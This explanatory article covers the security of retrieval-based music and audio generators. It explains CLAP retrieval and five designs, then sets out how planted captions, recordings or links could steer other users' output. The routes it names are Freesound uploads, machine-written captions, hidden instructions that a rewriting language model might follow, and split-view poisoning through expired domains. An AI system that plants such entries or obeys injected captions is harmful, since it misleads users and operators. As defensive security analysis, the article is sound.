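# Security of Music and Audio Generators That Retrieve from a Shared Knowledge Base

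## What is a retrieval-based music or audio generator?

A text-to-music model turns a written description into a recording of music. A text-to-audio model does the same for sound in general, such as footsteps, rain or a barking dog. Many of these models work from the description alone. A retrieval-based generator first searches a stored collection of recordings, captions (short texts that describe recordings), or both, and uses the closest matches to guide what it generates. This collection is called the knowledge base, and each item in it, usually a recording with its caption, is called an entry. Anyone who can add entries can therefore influence what the generator produces for other people.

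The generators come in two main families. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) explains the first using MusicGen, an open model from Meta. A companion program called a codec cuts sound into 50 frames per second and describes each frame with four tokens, each chosen from 2,048 options. MusicGen predicts these tokens in sequence, 200 for every second of music, and the codec turns them back into sound. Diffusion models, the other family, start from random noise and refine the whole clip over many steps. In both families, the request is converted into numbers that guide the prediction throughout.

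### What a short request leaves open

*Mental Damage* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example request "calm music for studying". This specifies a mood and a purpose, but not the tempo, instruments or texture (how dense or sparse the sound is). A slow solo piano would fit, as would a harp, a synthesiser drone or a soft drum loop. The model must still output specific sounds at a specific speed, so something other than the request determines these details.

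Music generators often fall back on their own habits. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) ran three open music models on 10,000 prompts from each of five recipes and measured the keys, tempi and instruments in the output. Each model kept returning to its own defaults. ACE-Step, for instance, seldom produced synthesisers or electric guitars, which were common in the output of the other two.

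Users' prompts tend to leave out details that a generator needs. Park and Arthur (2026), in *From Prompting to Describing*, took 200 prompts that people had typed into Udio, a commercial music generator, and asked listeners to describe the resulting clips. About 95% of the prompts named a genre and about 74% contained some story or scene, but they mentioned instruments, mood and music theory less often than the listeners did. Among the quarter of prompts that best matched the listeners' descriptions, 70% mentioned instruments, compared with 18% in the worst-matching quarter. Part of that gap arises because listeners mention instruments regardless of the prompt, so prompts that also mention them match more closely.

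Training makes the problem worse because developers often use long captions full of tempi, keys and chord progressions. *Workflow-Based Evaluation of Music Generation Systems* (2025) notes that expert annotations are far more detailed than what ordinary users write. According to *Making the Most of Limited Data* (2026), a model trained only on detailed captions may do badly on sparse ones.

However, Keating and colleagues also found that switching between prompt recipes typically changed the overall spread of the music less than half as much as switching between models did. This limits what prompting can do in general, but it does not show that any particular instruction has no effect, because they compared whole populations of clips. Two sets of prompts can yield the same share of pieces in G major even if each prompt changes its own clip. Adding detail to a prompt could therefore still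 be worthwhile, and planting bad detail could still be dangerous.

### Embeddings, CLAP and top-k retrieval

To find captions that suit a request, a computer has to compare meanings, usually with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or a sound, and similar items have lists that are close together. A single number rarely means anything on its own, so the computer compares items by the distance between their lists.

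Most systems in this field get their embeddings from CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining), a family of models that place text and sound in one shared space. In *CLAP*, Elizalde, Deshmukh and colleagues (2022) built the original model from two networks, one for audio and one for text, each of which outputs a list of 1,024 numbers. They trained it on 128,010 recordings with matching texts. Each training step uses a batch of N pairs, which gives N × N possible combinations of a recording and a text, of which N are correct. The step adjusts both networks to raise the similarity of the correct combinations relative to the others. After training, the text "a dog barks" lies near recordings of barking dogs, including recordings that were not in the training set.

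Cosine similarity is the standard measure of closeness. For two embeddings a and b it is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where a · b means multiplying the lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. The result is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

The retriever embeds the request, ranks the entries by their similarity to it, and returns the k most similar, known as the top-k. Common values of k are 3, 5 and 10. Because CLAP embeds both text and sound, a retriever can compare the request with the captions or directly with the recordings. The simplest way to use the retrieved entries is prompt augmentation, which adds their wording to the user's request, either directly or through a language model that rewrites the request.

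In a toy example with invented values, each embedding has only two numbers and the knowledge base holds four captions. The request "calm music for studying" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Every embedding has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers.

| Caption | Embedding | Similarity to the request |
|---|---|---|
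| Slow solo piano, soft dynamics, long reverb | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| Lo-fi drum loop at 70 beats per minute, warm electric piano | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.77 + 0.17 = 0.94 |
| Acoustic guitar ballad with male singer | (0.00, 1.00) | 0.00 + 0.60 = 0.60 |
| Fast distorted guitars, pounding drums | (0.60, −0.80) | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.00 |

With k = 2, the retriever returns the first two captions. The system appends their wording, and the generator receives this prompt: "Calm music for studying. This has elements of slow solo piano, soft dynamics, long reverb, lo-fi drum loop, 70 beats per minute, warm electric piano."

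The toy example follows the method in *A Retrieval Augmented Approach for Text-to-Music Generation*. Gonzales and Rudzicz embed each of the roughly 5,500 captions in MusicCaps, a public collection of ten-second music clips with descriptions, as a list of 512 numbers. They take the keyword lists of the top-k captions, remove duplicates and phrases such as "poor audio quality", and append the rest after the words "This has elements of". Their retriever ranks captions by straight-line distance, while the toy example uses cosine similarity. Both methods give the same order for embeddings of length 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

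### Two reasons to retrieve

The first reason to use retrieval is that users' requests can be vague. Retrieved captions supply the tempo, instruments and texture that the user left out, in vocabulary from the generator's training data. *Enhancing Text-to-Music Generation Through Retrieval-Augmented Prompt Rewrite* (Ding, McFee and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for novices based on this idea, in which a language model turns the retrieved terms into a short expert-style prompt.

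The second reason is that some sounds are rare in the training data. In *Retrieval-Augmented Text-to-Audio Generation*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked a text-to-audio model for a man talking, popping a bottle of champagne and laughing. The output included the talking but not the champagne or the laughter. Rewording the prompt would not have helped much, because the model had been trained on too few examples to reproduce the missing sounds. The researchers instead retrieved recordings with captions and fed features of both into the generator. *Feedback-driven Retrieval-augmented Audio Generation with Large Audio Language Models* (2025) describes a method that checks a generated clip for missing sounds and looks them up in an external database.

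For vague requests, a language model is now a strong alternative to retrieval, because it can invent the missing details from its general knowledge of music without searching a knowledge base. *Text-to-Music Generation via Structured Captions and Interpretable Evaluation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts a request into fields such as key, tempo and instruments and has a language model fill the empty ones. Its generator's CLAP score, which measures how well the music matches the prompt, was 0.344 when a language model filled the gaps, 0.332 when they stayed empty, and 0.298 when they were filled with values drawn at random from the training data. The original model, without any fields, scored 0.320. Added detail therefore improves the match when it suits the request and worsens it otherwise. Park and Arthur mention that Suno, a large commercial service, also rewrites requests extensively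 with a language model. A system of this kind that never consults outside entries has no knowledge base to poison. However, a better-worded prompt cannot supply a rare sound that hardly appeared in the generator's training data.

### Whose words are in the prompt?

In an ordinary generator, the user writes the prompt. In a retrieval-based one the user writes part of it, and the authors of the retrieved captions write the rest. Those authors may be strangers. An operator can fill the knowledge base by ingestion, which means collecting recordings and captions from outside sources and adding them to the store, and Wen and colleagues assume public sources of this kind. The generator then receives a single text with nothing in it to mark which words came from whom. The user typically hears the finished clip and never reads the captions behind it. (Ding and colleagues' system is an exception, because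 participants picked the terms themselves from the retrieved captions.)

The security question is how far a stranger can steer other people's music or audio through entries that the system treats as guidance, and what an operator can do about it. In the toy knowledge base, any new caption that scores above 0.94 displaces the lo-fi entry, and its wording replaces the drum loop and the electric piano. Wen and colleagues tried such an attack on a working music generator. Most other evidence comes from audio search, image generators and text systems, and it applies only partly to music.

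Security researchers call this kind of attack poisoning, and it can happen in two places that are easy to confuse. One is the training data, where an attacker plants bad examples that take effect only if the developer trains a model on them. The effect is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so deleting the bad examples afterwards does not remove it and the developer has to train again.

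Poisoning a knowledge base requires no training. An attacker plants an entry to change what the system produces for other people, and the entry has no effect until someone makes a request that matches it. The retriever then returns the entry, and its text or audio goes straight to the generator. Wen and colleagues' attack left the user's prompt, the retriever and the generator unchanged. This makes the attack easier to mount than poisoning training data, and also easier to undo, since the operator only has to find the entry and delete it. However, the same collection can serve as both training data and knowledge base. Yuan and colleagues trained their generator on AudioCaps, a public set of captioned sounds, and also retrieved from it, so a bad pair in such a collection could affect the output through either training or retrieval.

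### How researchers measure the effect

CLAP similarity is the cosine similarity between two CLAP embeddings, usually those of a request and the clip generated for it. Values for such pairs are much lower than those in the toy example, which compared text with text. Keating and colleagues' three models had average similarities between 0.16 and 0.25.

The measure is convenient but rather crude. *Human-CLAP* (Takano, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) compared it with listeners' ratings of 2,405 pairs of texts and general sounds and found a rank correlation of only about 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement. For music, Wu and colleagues found correlations between 0.165 and 0.235. *Don't CLAP* (Cheng and Lerch, 2026) found one reason, which is that such embeddings register which words a caption contains much better than how the words fit together. Cheng and Lerch swapped a single property between two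 instruments in a caption, so that "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became a clean guitar and a distorted piano, and tested whether four CLAP-type models still preferred the correct caption for the recording. Average accuracy ranged from 43% to 52%, which is about chance. The swapped caption's embedding was even closer to the original's than the embedding of a paraphrase with the same meaning was. This weakness matters as much for retrieval as for scoring. Modrzejewski and colleagues also warn that when one embedding is used both to guide the generator and to score its output, the system and its measure can share a blind spot.

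Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD) estimates how far a whole set of generated clips lies from a reference set of real recordings, and lower is better. Kilgour, Zuluaga and colleagues (2018), in *Fréchet Audio Distance*, embed both sets, summarise each by its mean μ and its covariance matrix Σ (which records how the numbers spread and vary together), and compute

FAD = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2√(Σ₁Σ₂)),

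where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With MusicGen, Gonzales and Rudzicz measured 0.34 for full captions, 0.41 for a single keyword and 0.47 for no prompt at all, which fits the complaint about vague requests. Such numbers only make sense within one study, because FAD shifts with the choice of embedding and with the number of clips, as *Adapting Frechet Audio Distance for Generative Music Evaluation* (2023) demonstrates. It also has little to offer on whether one particular user got the wrong music. A set of well-produced horror cues could score perfectly well against a reference set that contains film music.

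Precision and recall describe the retrieval step. In a poisoning experiment, precision is the share of the top-k results that are planted entries, and recall is the share of the planted entries that appear in the top k. High values mean the attacker succeeded, unlike in ordinary search, where they mean the system retrieved well. The maximum of each depends on k. If an attacker plants five captions for a request and k is 3, precision can reach 1 but recall cannot exceed 0.6. If k is 10, recall can reach 1 but precision cannot exceed 0.5.

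## How does retrieved material change what is generated?

Retrieved material can reach a generator by two routes. Retrieved words are added to the prompt, where the generator handles them like anything the user typed. Retrieved recordings are converted into numbers and fed directly into the generator's inner layers. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers published five designs that use these routes, two for music and three for sound in general. Their generators are now dated, but systems from 2026 still take in outside material in much the same ways. The route determines which part of an entry an attacker would have to tamper with.

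### Adding retrieved words to the prompt

The toy example in the previous section followed the simplest design, in which Gonzales and Rudzicz append keywords from similar MusicCaps entries to a MusicGen prompt. They leave MusicGen unchanged, so it processes a retrieved "lo-fi drum loop" the same way as the user's "calm".

The retrieved words may even affect the output more than the user's own. Wen and colleagues note that captions in training data often describe tempo, timbre and texture, so these descriptions control a model reliably. Phrases such as "music for studying" are rarer and fit many styles. An augmented prompt therefore tends to combine a vague request from the user with specific descriptions written by strangers.

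Gonzales and Rudzicz tested their design with keywords from the 3, 5 and 10 closest entries. As a control, they also appended random keywords, which shows the effect of retrieving irrelevant material. For comparison, MusicGen had an FAD of 0.344 (lower is better) when given only a full MusicCaps caption.

| Entries used (k) | FAD, similar entries | FAD, random keywords | CLAP score, similar entries | CLAP score, random keywords |
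|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.336 | 0.364 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| 5 | 0.319 | 0.443 | 0.281 | 0.236 |
| 10 | 0.350 | 0.416 | 0.285 | 0.220 |

Relevant keywords helped a little, and five entries worked best. With ten, the advantage was gone, perhaps because a long list of attributes distracts from the important ones. With five entries, relevant keywords lowered (improved) FAD by 0.025 compared with the full caption, while random keywords raised it by 0.099. Gonzales and Rudzicz also computed FAD with two other embeddings, and with five entries the harm from random keywords was again at least three times the gain from relevant ones.

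The CLAP scores are harder to interpret. Full captions without retrieval scored 0.100, less than half the score of prompts padded with random keywords. Gonzales and Rudzicz explain differences between scores by how easy the words in a prompt are to match, which suggests that they compared each clip with the prompt that produced it, including any added words. If so, part of the high score for random keywords comes from MusicGen following words unrelated to the request. That would be bad for security, but the paper does not establish it.

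The random control is also a poor model of an attack, because keywords from five unrelated clips push the output in different directions, while an attacker could plant five entries that all push it the same way. The benefit of relevant keywords may also be overstated. The paper does not mention excluding a prompt's own entry from the search, so the retriever may sometimes have returned the keywords that describe the reference clip itself.

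This design uses only an entry's text for both search and generation, so tampering with the recording would achieve nothing. The system searches by the free-text caption but appends the separate keyword list, and it never checks that the two agree. An entry could have an ordinary caption about calm piano music and a keyword list that describes something else. Gonzales and Rudzicz also tried searching by the keyword lists, which prevents this mismatch because the same text is both searched and appended, but the FAD was slightly worse at k = 3 and k = 5.

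Added words can change the tuning of generated music as well as its mood and instrumentation. *MazzikaAI* (Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues, 2026) steers Lyria RealTime, a streaming music model from Google, while a musician plays along on a keyboard. It describes the performance in words and adds an explanation of the Arabic maqam (melodic mode) in use, including the notes that fall between the keys of a piano. These descriptions significantly increased the quarter-tone content of the music, even though the model leans towards Western tuning and was not retrained. The words come from a knowledge base that the researchers wrote by hand, so strangers cannot add to it. An open knowledge base would give strangers the same kind of control.

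### Letting a language model rewrite the prompt

In the system by Ding and colleagues, CLAP finds the MusicCaps captions most similar to a novice's prompt, comparing the prompt with either the captions' text or the sound of their recordings. People then pick useful terms from these captions. Because a plain list of keywords can be clumsy or contradictory, GPT-3.5 turns the terms into a short expert-style prompt, from which Stable Audio 2.0, a commercial generator, produces the music.

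The researchers compared the retrieval-based rewrites with rewrites from a language model that did no retrieval and was fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of extra weights. Participants rated the music for expertness, musicality, production quality and preference, in a counterbalanced design meant to keep the expert prompts from biasing them. Both kinds of rewrite beat the novice prompts, and the retrieval-based rewrites did better overall. The result is encouraging, but Ding and colleagues presented the work as early research. Because it combines retrieval with human judgement, it does not show how well a fully automatic version would do.

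Wen and colleagues describe the automatic version, in which the retrieved captions go straight to the language model. The outcome depends on the captions and on what the model keeps from them. The model could weaken a bad caption by dropping details that clash with the request. It could also work a strange phrase into fluent prose, so that even a person reading the final prompt would not notice it. A language model may also follow instructions hidden in a caption, a risk that simple concatenation does not pose in the same way.

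In this design, the recording affects whether its caption appears among the top-k when the system ranks entries by sound, but the generator receives only text.

In *Libretto* (2026), a language model agent writes symbolic music (notes rather than audio), and retrieval supplies it with musical targets from a corpus of existing pieces. Without retrieval, the agent's film music had more varied chord movements than 97% of the corpus, and its widest chords were narrower than those in almost all of the corpus. With retrieval, these two features moved to the 46th and 59th percentiles respectively. The share of rising melodic steps overshot, falling from the 98th percentile to the 12th. Retrieval thus pulls the music towards what is typical of the corpus, which is useful as long as the corpus is reliable.

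*MIRA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes the newest system of this kind, an agent that looks up the artists, songs or scenes in a request and translates them into general musical traits. It appends a short text with these traits to the user's unchanged request. A language model then turns the request and the looked-up evidence into a checklist, with items such as "flute parts" or "bright major-key tonality". The generator makes up to nine versions, an audio language model scores each one against the checklist, and the agent revises the prompt between rounds.

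To isolate the effect of the lookups, the researchers generated nine clips for each of 20 requests and kept the best one, both with and without lookups. For traits that the request only implied, the lookups raised the score from 0.719 to 0.748 with one generator and from 0.775 to 0.800 with another. For requirements that the user had stated explicitly, the score hardly changed (0.874 to 0.871 and 0.910 to 0.911). When nobody has tampered with the retrieved text, it mostly affects what the user did not specify. A detailed request may therefore offer some protection, although this experiment did not include any attempts to override the user.

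MIRA also has a weakness that simpler systems lack. Its checklist draws on the same evidence as the prompt, so one false claim would end up in both. The agent would then prefer clips that match the false claim and revise the others towards it. Liu and colleagues filter the evidence before using it, requiring each claim to have supporting text, a flag that marks it as usable and a confidence of at least 0.45. However, the filter only checks that these fields contain acceptable values, and those values come from the lookup tools and a language model.

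### Feeding in recordings together with their captions

Re-AudioLDM, by Yuan and colleagues, uses retrieved recordings as well as text, because text alone is not enough to generate a sound that was rare in the model's training data. The system extends AudioLDM, a diffusion model, and generates general sound, not music.

The system first finds the entries whose captions are closest to the request. One network (AudioMAE) summarises each recording as a list of numbers and another (T5) does the same for each caption. The system joins the summaries of all k recordings into one sequence and those of all k captions into another. These sequences enter the generator through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets a model draw on outside material while it works:

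Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Here Q (the queries) comes from the unfinished sound, K (the keys) and V (the values) come from the retrieved material, and d is the length of each query. The model compares each part of the unfinished sound with each piece of retrieved material. The softmax turns these comparisons into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values under those weights. A piece that matches well gets a large weight, which leaves less for the others. With three retrieved pairs, a planted one could therefore have much more or much less than a third of the influence.

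Re-AudioLDM learns to use this material during training. Its developers add noise ε to a compressed recording, which gives a noisy version zₙ at step n, and train the model to predict the noise by minimising

‖ε − ε_θ(zₙ, n, Eᵗ, Attn(Eʳᵃ, Eʳᵗ))‖².

In this formula, ε_θ is the model's prediction, Eᵗ is the embedding of the request, and Eʳᵃ and Eʳᵗ are the summaries of the retrieved recordings and captions. If the retrieved material helps predict the noise, training strengthens the model's reliance on it. Yuan and colleagues took this material from AudioCaps, a dataset of audio clips captioned by people, so training did little to teach the model that entries might be misleading.

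Retrieval had a large effect. The model's CLAP score (the cosine similarity multiplied by 100) rose from 26.75 without retrieval to 31.05 with three retrieved recordings, and to 37.07 when their captions were added. CLAP was also used to select the entries, so these scores may overstate the improvement, but FAD improved too, from 2.31 without retrieval to 1.95 with recordings and 1.48 with recordings and captions. Yuan and colleagues think that the model learns what individual sounds are like from the recordings, and that the captions help it learn how the sounds relate to one another. They did not test captions alone, so the experiment cannot completely separate the two contributions. Retrieving more pairs helped little. The gains slowed after about five pairs and levelled off at around ten, with a CLAP score of 37.15.

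Retrieval helped most with rare sounds. Re-AudioLDM's CLAP score was less than 3 points lower for the rarest sounds than for the most common ones, while other models' scores fell more. Requests for rare sounds are probably also the most exposed to tampering, because the generator learned little about these sounds in training and the database may hold few genuine entries that could be retrieved instead of a bad one.

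In this design, the system retrieves an entry by its caption and passes both the caption and the recording to the generator. The caption therefore also influences the result. The system never checks whether the recording matches the caption, so an attacker could get a harmful recording retrieved by giving it a suitable caption, without altering the sound.

### Feeding in recordings without captions

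Good captions take effort to write, and many recordings have none, so *Audiobox TTA-RAG* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) retrieves only recordings, not captions. It adds retrieval to Audiobox, an audio generator from Meta, and searches more than 1.8 million clips from AudioSet, each about ten seconds long.

CLAP compares the text of the request directly with the sound of every clip. The system converts the best matches into numbers and labels each clip with its rank. A small network then uses the request to pick out relevant information from the clips, again through cross-attention. The system joins the result to the embedding of the request, and this combined sequence guides the generator.

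Yang and colleagues tested the system on 5,546 clips of sounds missing from its training data. The CLAP score rose from 20.40 without retrieval to 27.71 with three retrieved clips and 29.01 with ten. For 601 clips of sounds that occurred fewer than three times in training, it rose from 23.98 without retrieval to 30.12 with three retrieved clips and 31.92 with ten.

How much a generator relies on retrieved audio appears to depend on how it was trained. During training, the developers already have the recording that the model should produce, so they can search for others that sound like it. They also trained a version that searched by text instead, which found less similar clips. In the test on missing sounds, both versions received the same three clips, retrieved from AudioSet by text. The version trained with closer matches scored 27.71, while the other scored only 21.19, barely more than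 the model without retrieval. Training with closer matches had apparently taught the model to make more use of the clips it receives. If so, the training that makes retrieval useful also makes a generator easier to mislead.

The system behaved differently with ordinary sounds that it had learned in training. On the AudioCaps test set, retrieving three clips from AudioSet raised the CLAP score from 34.21 to 37.73 but worsened FAD from 2.54 to 4.73. With ten clips, FAD reached 6.57. Yang and colleagues explain that retrieval can make the output more like the retrieved clips and less like the test recordings. In support, they report that FAD rose only to 3.54 when the system retrieved three clips from AudioCaps, which resemble the test recordings more closely.

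They add, fairly, that a higher FAD need not mean worse sound, but for security the shift itself matters more. Even without an attack, the contents of the database changed the character of the output, and more clips changed it further. The CLAP score improved, so an operator who looked only at that score would have missed the shift.

Captions are not used here, so a false caption would have no effect. An attacker would instead need a recording whose embedding lies close to the request and whose sound steers the result. This is harder than writing a caption, but a reviewer cannot skim a recording as they can a line of text.

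### Retrieving only the missing sounds

Yuan and colleagues and Yang and colleagues trained their generators to work with retrieval, which is expensive and ties the generator to one design. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AudioRAG+*, add retrieval to a finished generator and use it only to repair mistakes. This is the feedback method from the previous section, and it works in four steps:

1. The generator produces a clip from the user's request as usual.
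2. An audio language model listens to the clip and names any sounds that the request mentions but the clip lacks.
3. CLAP looks up a recording of the missing sound in the database.
4. The generator tries again, with the retrieved recording as an additional guide.

For the last step, Zhao and colleagues give the generator a second set of cross-attention layers. The original layers draw on the request and produce an output z_t. The new ones draw on the retrieved recording and produce z_a. The system adds the two:

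z_new = z_t + λ z_a.

The number λ controls how strongly the retrieved audio affects the result, so it works like a dial for the database's influence. Suppose that one number inside the generator is 0.6 according to the request and that the retrieved recording contributes −0.4. With λ = 0, the result is 0.6 and the recording has no effect. With λ = 0.5 it is 0.4, with λ = 1 it is 0.2, and with λ = 2 it is −0.2, so the recording has reversed its sign. (The values are invented, and a real generator repeats this sum for a huge number of values.)

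Zhao and colleagues train only the new layers, so an operator who suspects a problem with the database can restore the original generator exactly by setting λ to 0. Above 0, the effect depends on both λ and the size of z_a for a given recording, so λ does not set a fixed percentage. Lowering λ weakens the influence of good and bad recordings alike. Zhao and colleagues report no results for different values of λ, so their experiments do not show how much influence could be removed before the repairs stop working.

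The repairs depend on how good the original generator is. Zhao and colleagues tried the method on two generators, first with familiar sounds from AudioCaps and then with RiTTA, a test set that differs more from the training data.

| Generator | CLAP score on AudioCaps, without and with retrieval | CLAP score on RiTTA, without and with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM2 | 45.20 → 46.22 | 29.0 → 34.2 |
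| TangoFlux | 58.60 → 58.60 | 43.3 → 43.7 |

Retrieval did not raise the CLAP score of TangoFlux, the stronger generator, on familiar sounds and raised it very little on RiTTA, although it improved FAD on RiTTA from 7.3 to 5.1. As generators get better, retrieval may be worth its risks only for sounds that they still cannot produce.

The method exposes fewer requests to the database because a clip with nothing missing needs no retrieval. This only holds if the audio language model correctly judges what is missing. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that can process sound and text. Before fine-tuning, it often named sounds that were not missing. They fine-tuned it on 45,222 examples, and the similarity between its answers and the correct ones, measured by BERTScore, rose from 53.8% to 93.3%. A wrong answer can still trigger an unnecessary search. As the method is described,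 the model checks only the first clip, so it would not catch a bad recording introduced during the repair.

An attacker would again have to tamper with the recording, because the search compares text with sound and ignores captions. But the query here is the name of a missing sound rather than the user's full request, so a planted recording would only have to match a short description, such as "champagne cork popping".

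Music generators can now take in audio in similar ways. *DiffSynth-Music* (2026) describes an add-on that converts a reference recording into extra keys and values for a music generator's attention layers. One version adopts the style of the reference, and others follow its beat, vocals or accompaniment. The user supplies the recording, so there is no shared knowledge base to poison. If a retriever chose the reference instead, the generator would depend on the database much as the three sound generators above do.

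### Which part of an entry could do harm

The table lists the parts of an entry that can, by design, affect the output. Experiments are needed to show whether an attacker can exploit them in practice.

| Design | What the system retrieves | Where it enters | Tampering that could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added words (Gonzales and Rudzicz) | Keywords of entries with similar captions | End of the prompt | Caption, including its keyword list |
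| Rewriting (Ding and colleagues) | Captions that are similar by text or by sound | Prompt, after a language model rewrites it | Caption; the recording only when the search ranks by sound |
| Recordings with captions (Yuan and colleagues) | Recordings and their captions | Cross-attention layers of the generator | Both |
| Recordings without captions (Yang and colleagues) | Recordings | A separate audio encoder, whose output joins the embedding of the request | Recording |
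| Feedback loop (Zhao and colleagues) | A recording of a missing sound | Extra cross-attention layers, with strength λ | Recording |

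## How could a bad entry reach the database?

An entry goes through several steps before a generator can retrieve it. Someone uploads a recording, and a person or a program writes a caption for it. A research group then publishes a list of these pairs, which other people copy or use to download the recordings. Finally, an operator loads the pairs into a knowledge base and computes their embeddings. An attacker could interfere at any of these steps, but some require a job as an annotator and others only a free account.

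The systems described so far draw mainly on four public collections. Outsiders cannot add entries to AudioSet, MusicCaps or AudioCaps, but anyone can submit sounds to Freesound.

| Collection | What the publisher distributes | Who supplied the text | Who can add entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet | YouTube video IDs, times, sound labels and numerical features | Annotators, who confirmed suggested labels | Google |
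| MusicCaps | YouTube video IDs, times, captions and keyword lists | Ten professional musicians | Google |
| AudioCaps | YouTube video IDs, times and captions | 108 paid crowd workers | The researchers who built it |
| Freesound | Audio files with descriptions | The uploaders | Any user, subject to a moderator's approval |

### Who wrote the lists of YouTube clips?

MusicCaps and AudioCaps are built on AudioSet, a set of about two million ten-second clips from YouTube. Google picked candidate clips using YouTube's metadata and a search of the videos' content, and annotators then confirmed which sounds they could hear. A video's uploader could influence whether a clip was considered, but the annotators decided its final labels.

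Google publishes AudioSet as text files in which each line gives a video ID, a start time, an end time and the labels. It also offers 128 numbers per second that summarise each clip's sound, but not the audio itself. In *How to download easily the audio files instead of the provided features*, Deng (2017) asked for the audio, and a member of the AudioSet team replied that downloading it was against YouTube's terms of service.

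The MusicCaps release described in Google's *Dataset Card for MusicCaps* (2023) has one data file and no audio, and Google last changed it in March 2023. Each of the file's 5,521 rows points to ten seconds of a YouTube video and adds a caption, a keyword list and a number that identifies the caption's author. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Google's statement that ten professional musicians wrote the captions.

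The captions in AudioCaps came from a much larger group. In *AudioCaps*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) hired 108 caption writers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 10 cents per clip. Applicants needed at least 1,000 accepted jobs and a 95% approval rate, and they had to pass a test that the researchers marked by hand. Three other workers reviewed the captions, and the researchers periodically blacklisted malicious writers. The test was meant to catch people who ignored the instructions, for example by transcribing speech or only listing the hints. It might not have stopped a writer whose captions were accurate but worded to steer a future generator. AudioCaps also leaves out all 151 of AudioSet's music labels, so it would be an unlikely place to plant a caption aimed at music.

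It is therefore mostly too late for an attacker to write directly into these lists. Wen and colleagues name MusicCaps as an example of a public source through which malicious pairs could enter a system, but an outsider cannot add a row to Google's file without Google's approval or access to its account. Their experiment put the planted captions directly into the knowledge base, so it measures the captions' effect once they are there, not how difficult it is to insert them.

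### Captions written by machines

Writing captions by hand is slow, so some newer collections use language models. A language model wrote the captions in *AllMusicCaps* from professional album reviews on the website AllMusic. The collection links the captions to YouTube videos, again without including the audio, and its publishers warn that the captions may contain errors or biases.

This also lets whoever wrote the text that the model summarises affect an entry. Professional reviewers are an unlikely threat, but a similar pipeline could take its text from user reviews, comments or video descriptions. A stranger could then shape a caption by posting something that the model repeats, without any access to the dataset.

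Other models write captions from the sound alone. Yang and colleagues used one, Audio Flamingo, to caption AudioSet clips for their tests, because AudioSet has labels but no detailed human-written descriptions. If an operator filled a knowledge base this way, an attacker could no longer choose the words of a caption and would have to make a recording that the captioning model describes the way they want.

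### What do Freesound's moderators check?

Freesound is the easiest of the four collections to write to. Universitat Pompeu Fabra (UPF) in Barcelona runs the site, which held more than 675,000 sounds in February 2025, according to UPF's *In 2025… Freesound turns 20!* (2025). Users added 56,964 of them in 2024, according to UPF's *20 years of Freesound, the leading platform for sharing CC licensed sounds*. The site distributes the audio files themselves, and the uploader writes the description. Outside programs can search and download sounds, and upload new ones with descriptions, through an interface that Creative Commons describes. An attacker could therefore automate the uploads but not their approval.

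Volunteer moderators review new sounds on Freesound before they appear. In *How long does moderation usually take* (justinrpg, 2012), a moderator said the wait was typically 24 to 48 hours. In more recent forum posts, some uploaders reported waiting more than a week.

Much of Freesound's review concerns ownership. The moderators' standard replies ask whether a synthesiser sound contains samples and whether a performer agreed to the recording. In one case, a user uploaded a street performance by a wind quintet that had agreed to the recording. A moderator still contacted the group, and its president refused permission.

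Moderators also look at descriptions. One Freesound moderator advised an uploader to describe the sound in a simple phrase, say how it was made, and leave out invented stories and anything irrelevant. Someone who listens to a sound and reads such a description would probably notice if a recording of rain were described as church bells.

However, a harmful entry can be truthful. A slow, hollow drone could carry the description "slow sustained drone, soft, for sleep", and every word would be defensible. Moderators decide whether a sound belongs on Freesound, and they have no reason to consider how its description would affect a stranger's request to a music generator. The rules on music are more of an obstacle, because moderators generally accept short jingles, loops, stems and abstract ambient pieces but not finished songs. Freesound is therefore a better route into generators of sound effects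 or ambient music than into generators of pop songs.

Users can also post text on the site to mislead machines deliberately. In a forum thread about approval, one experienced Freesound user posted a fake tip addressed to "ChatGPT etc". According to the tip, a sound would be approved if its description said that the uploader was not a spammer. The user had just complained that spammers and their AI tools were reading the thread, so the tip was evidently a trap for them. The trap was harmless, but setting it took only one forum post and no technical skill.

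### Can the sound behind a link change?

When a dataset is published as a list of links instead of a collection of files, an attacker can later change the content behind a link. Anyone who downloads that content afterward gets something different from what the people who made the list saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this attack split-view poisoning.

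Carlini and colleagues studied ten image datasets that consist mostly of web addresses with captions. Web domains expire when their owners stop paying, and anyone can then buy them and serve new content from the old addresses. The researchers looked up every domain in the datasets and checked which expired ones were for sale. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset, which is about 41,000 of the 408 million images in LAION-400M.

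To find out whether anyone would have received the altered images, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the requests. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They served no images from these domains. To test the effect of poisoning, they replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model misclassified a chosen image in 60% of the trials.

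These figures are for training on images. Poisoning a knowledge base could cost well below $60, because the attacker needs only a few entries that match the target request rather than a fixed share of the data. But the attacker can change only the content behind the links in such a list, not the captions, and so would have to find a suitable caption whose link is on a domain for sale.

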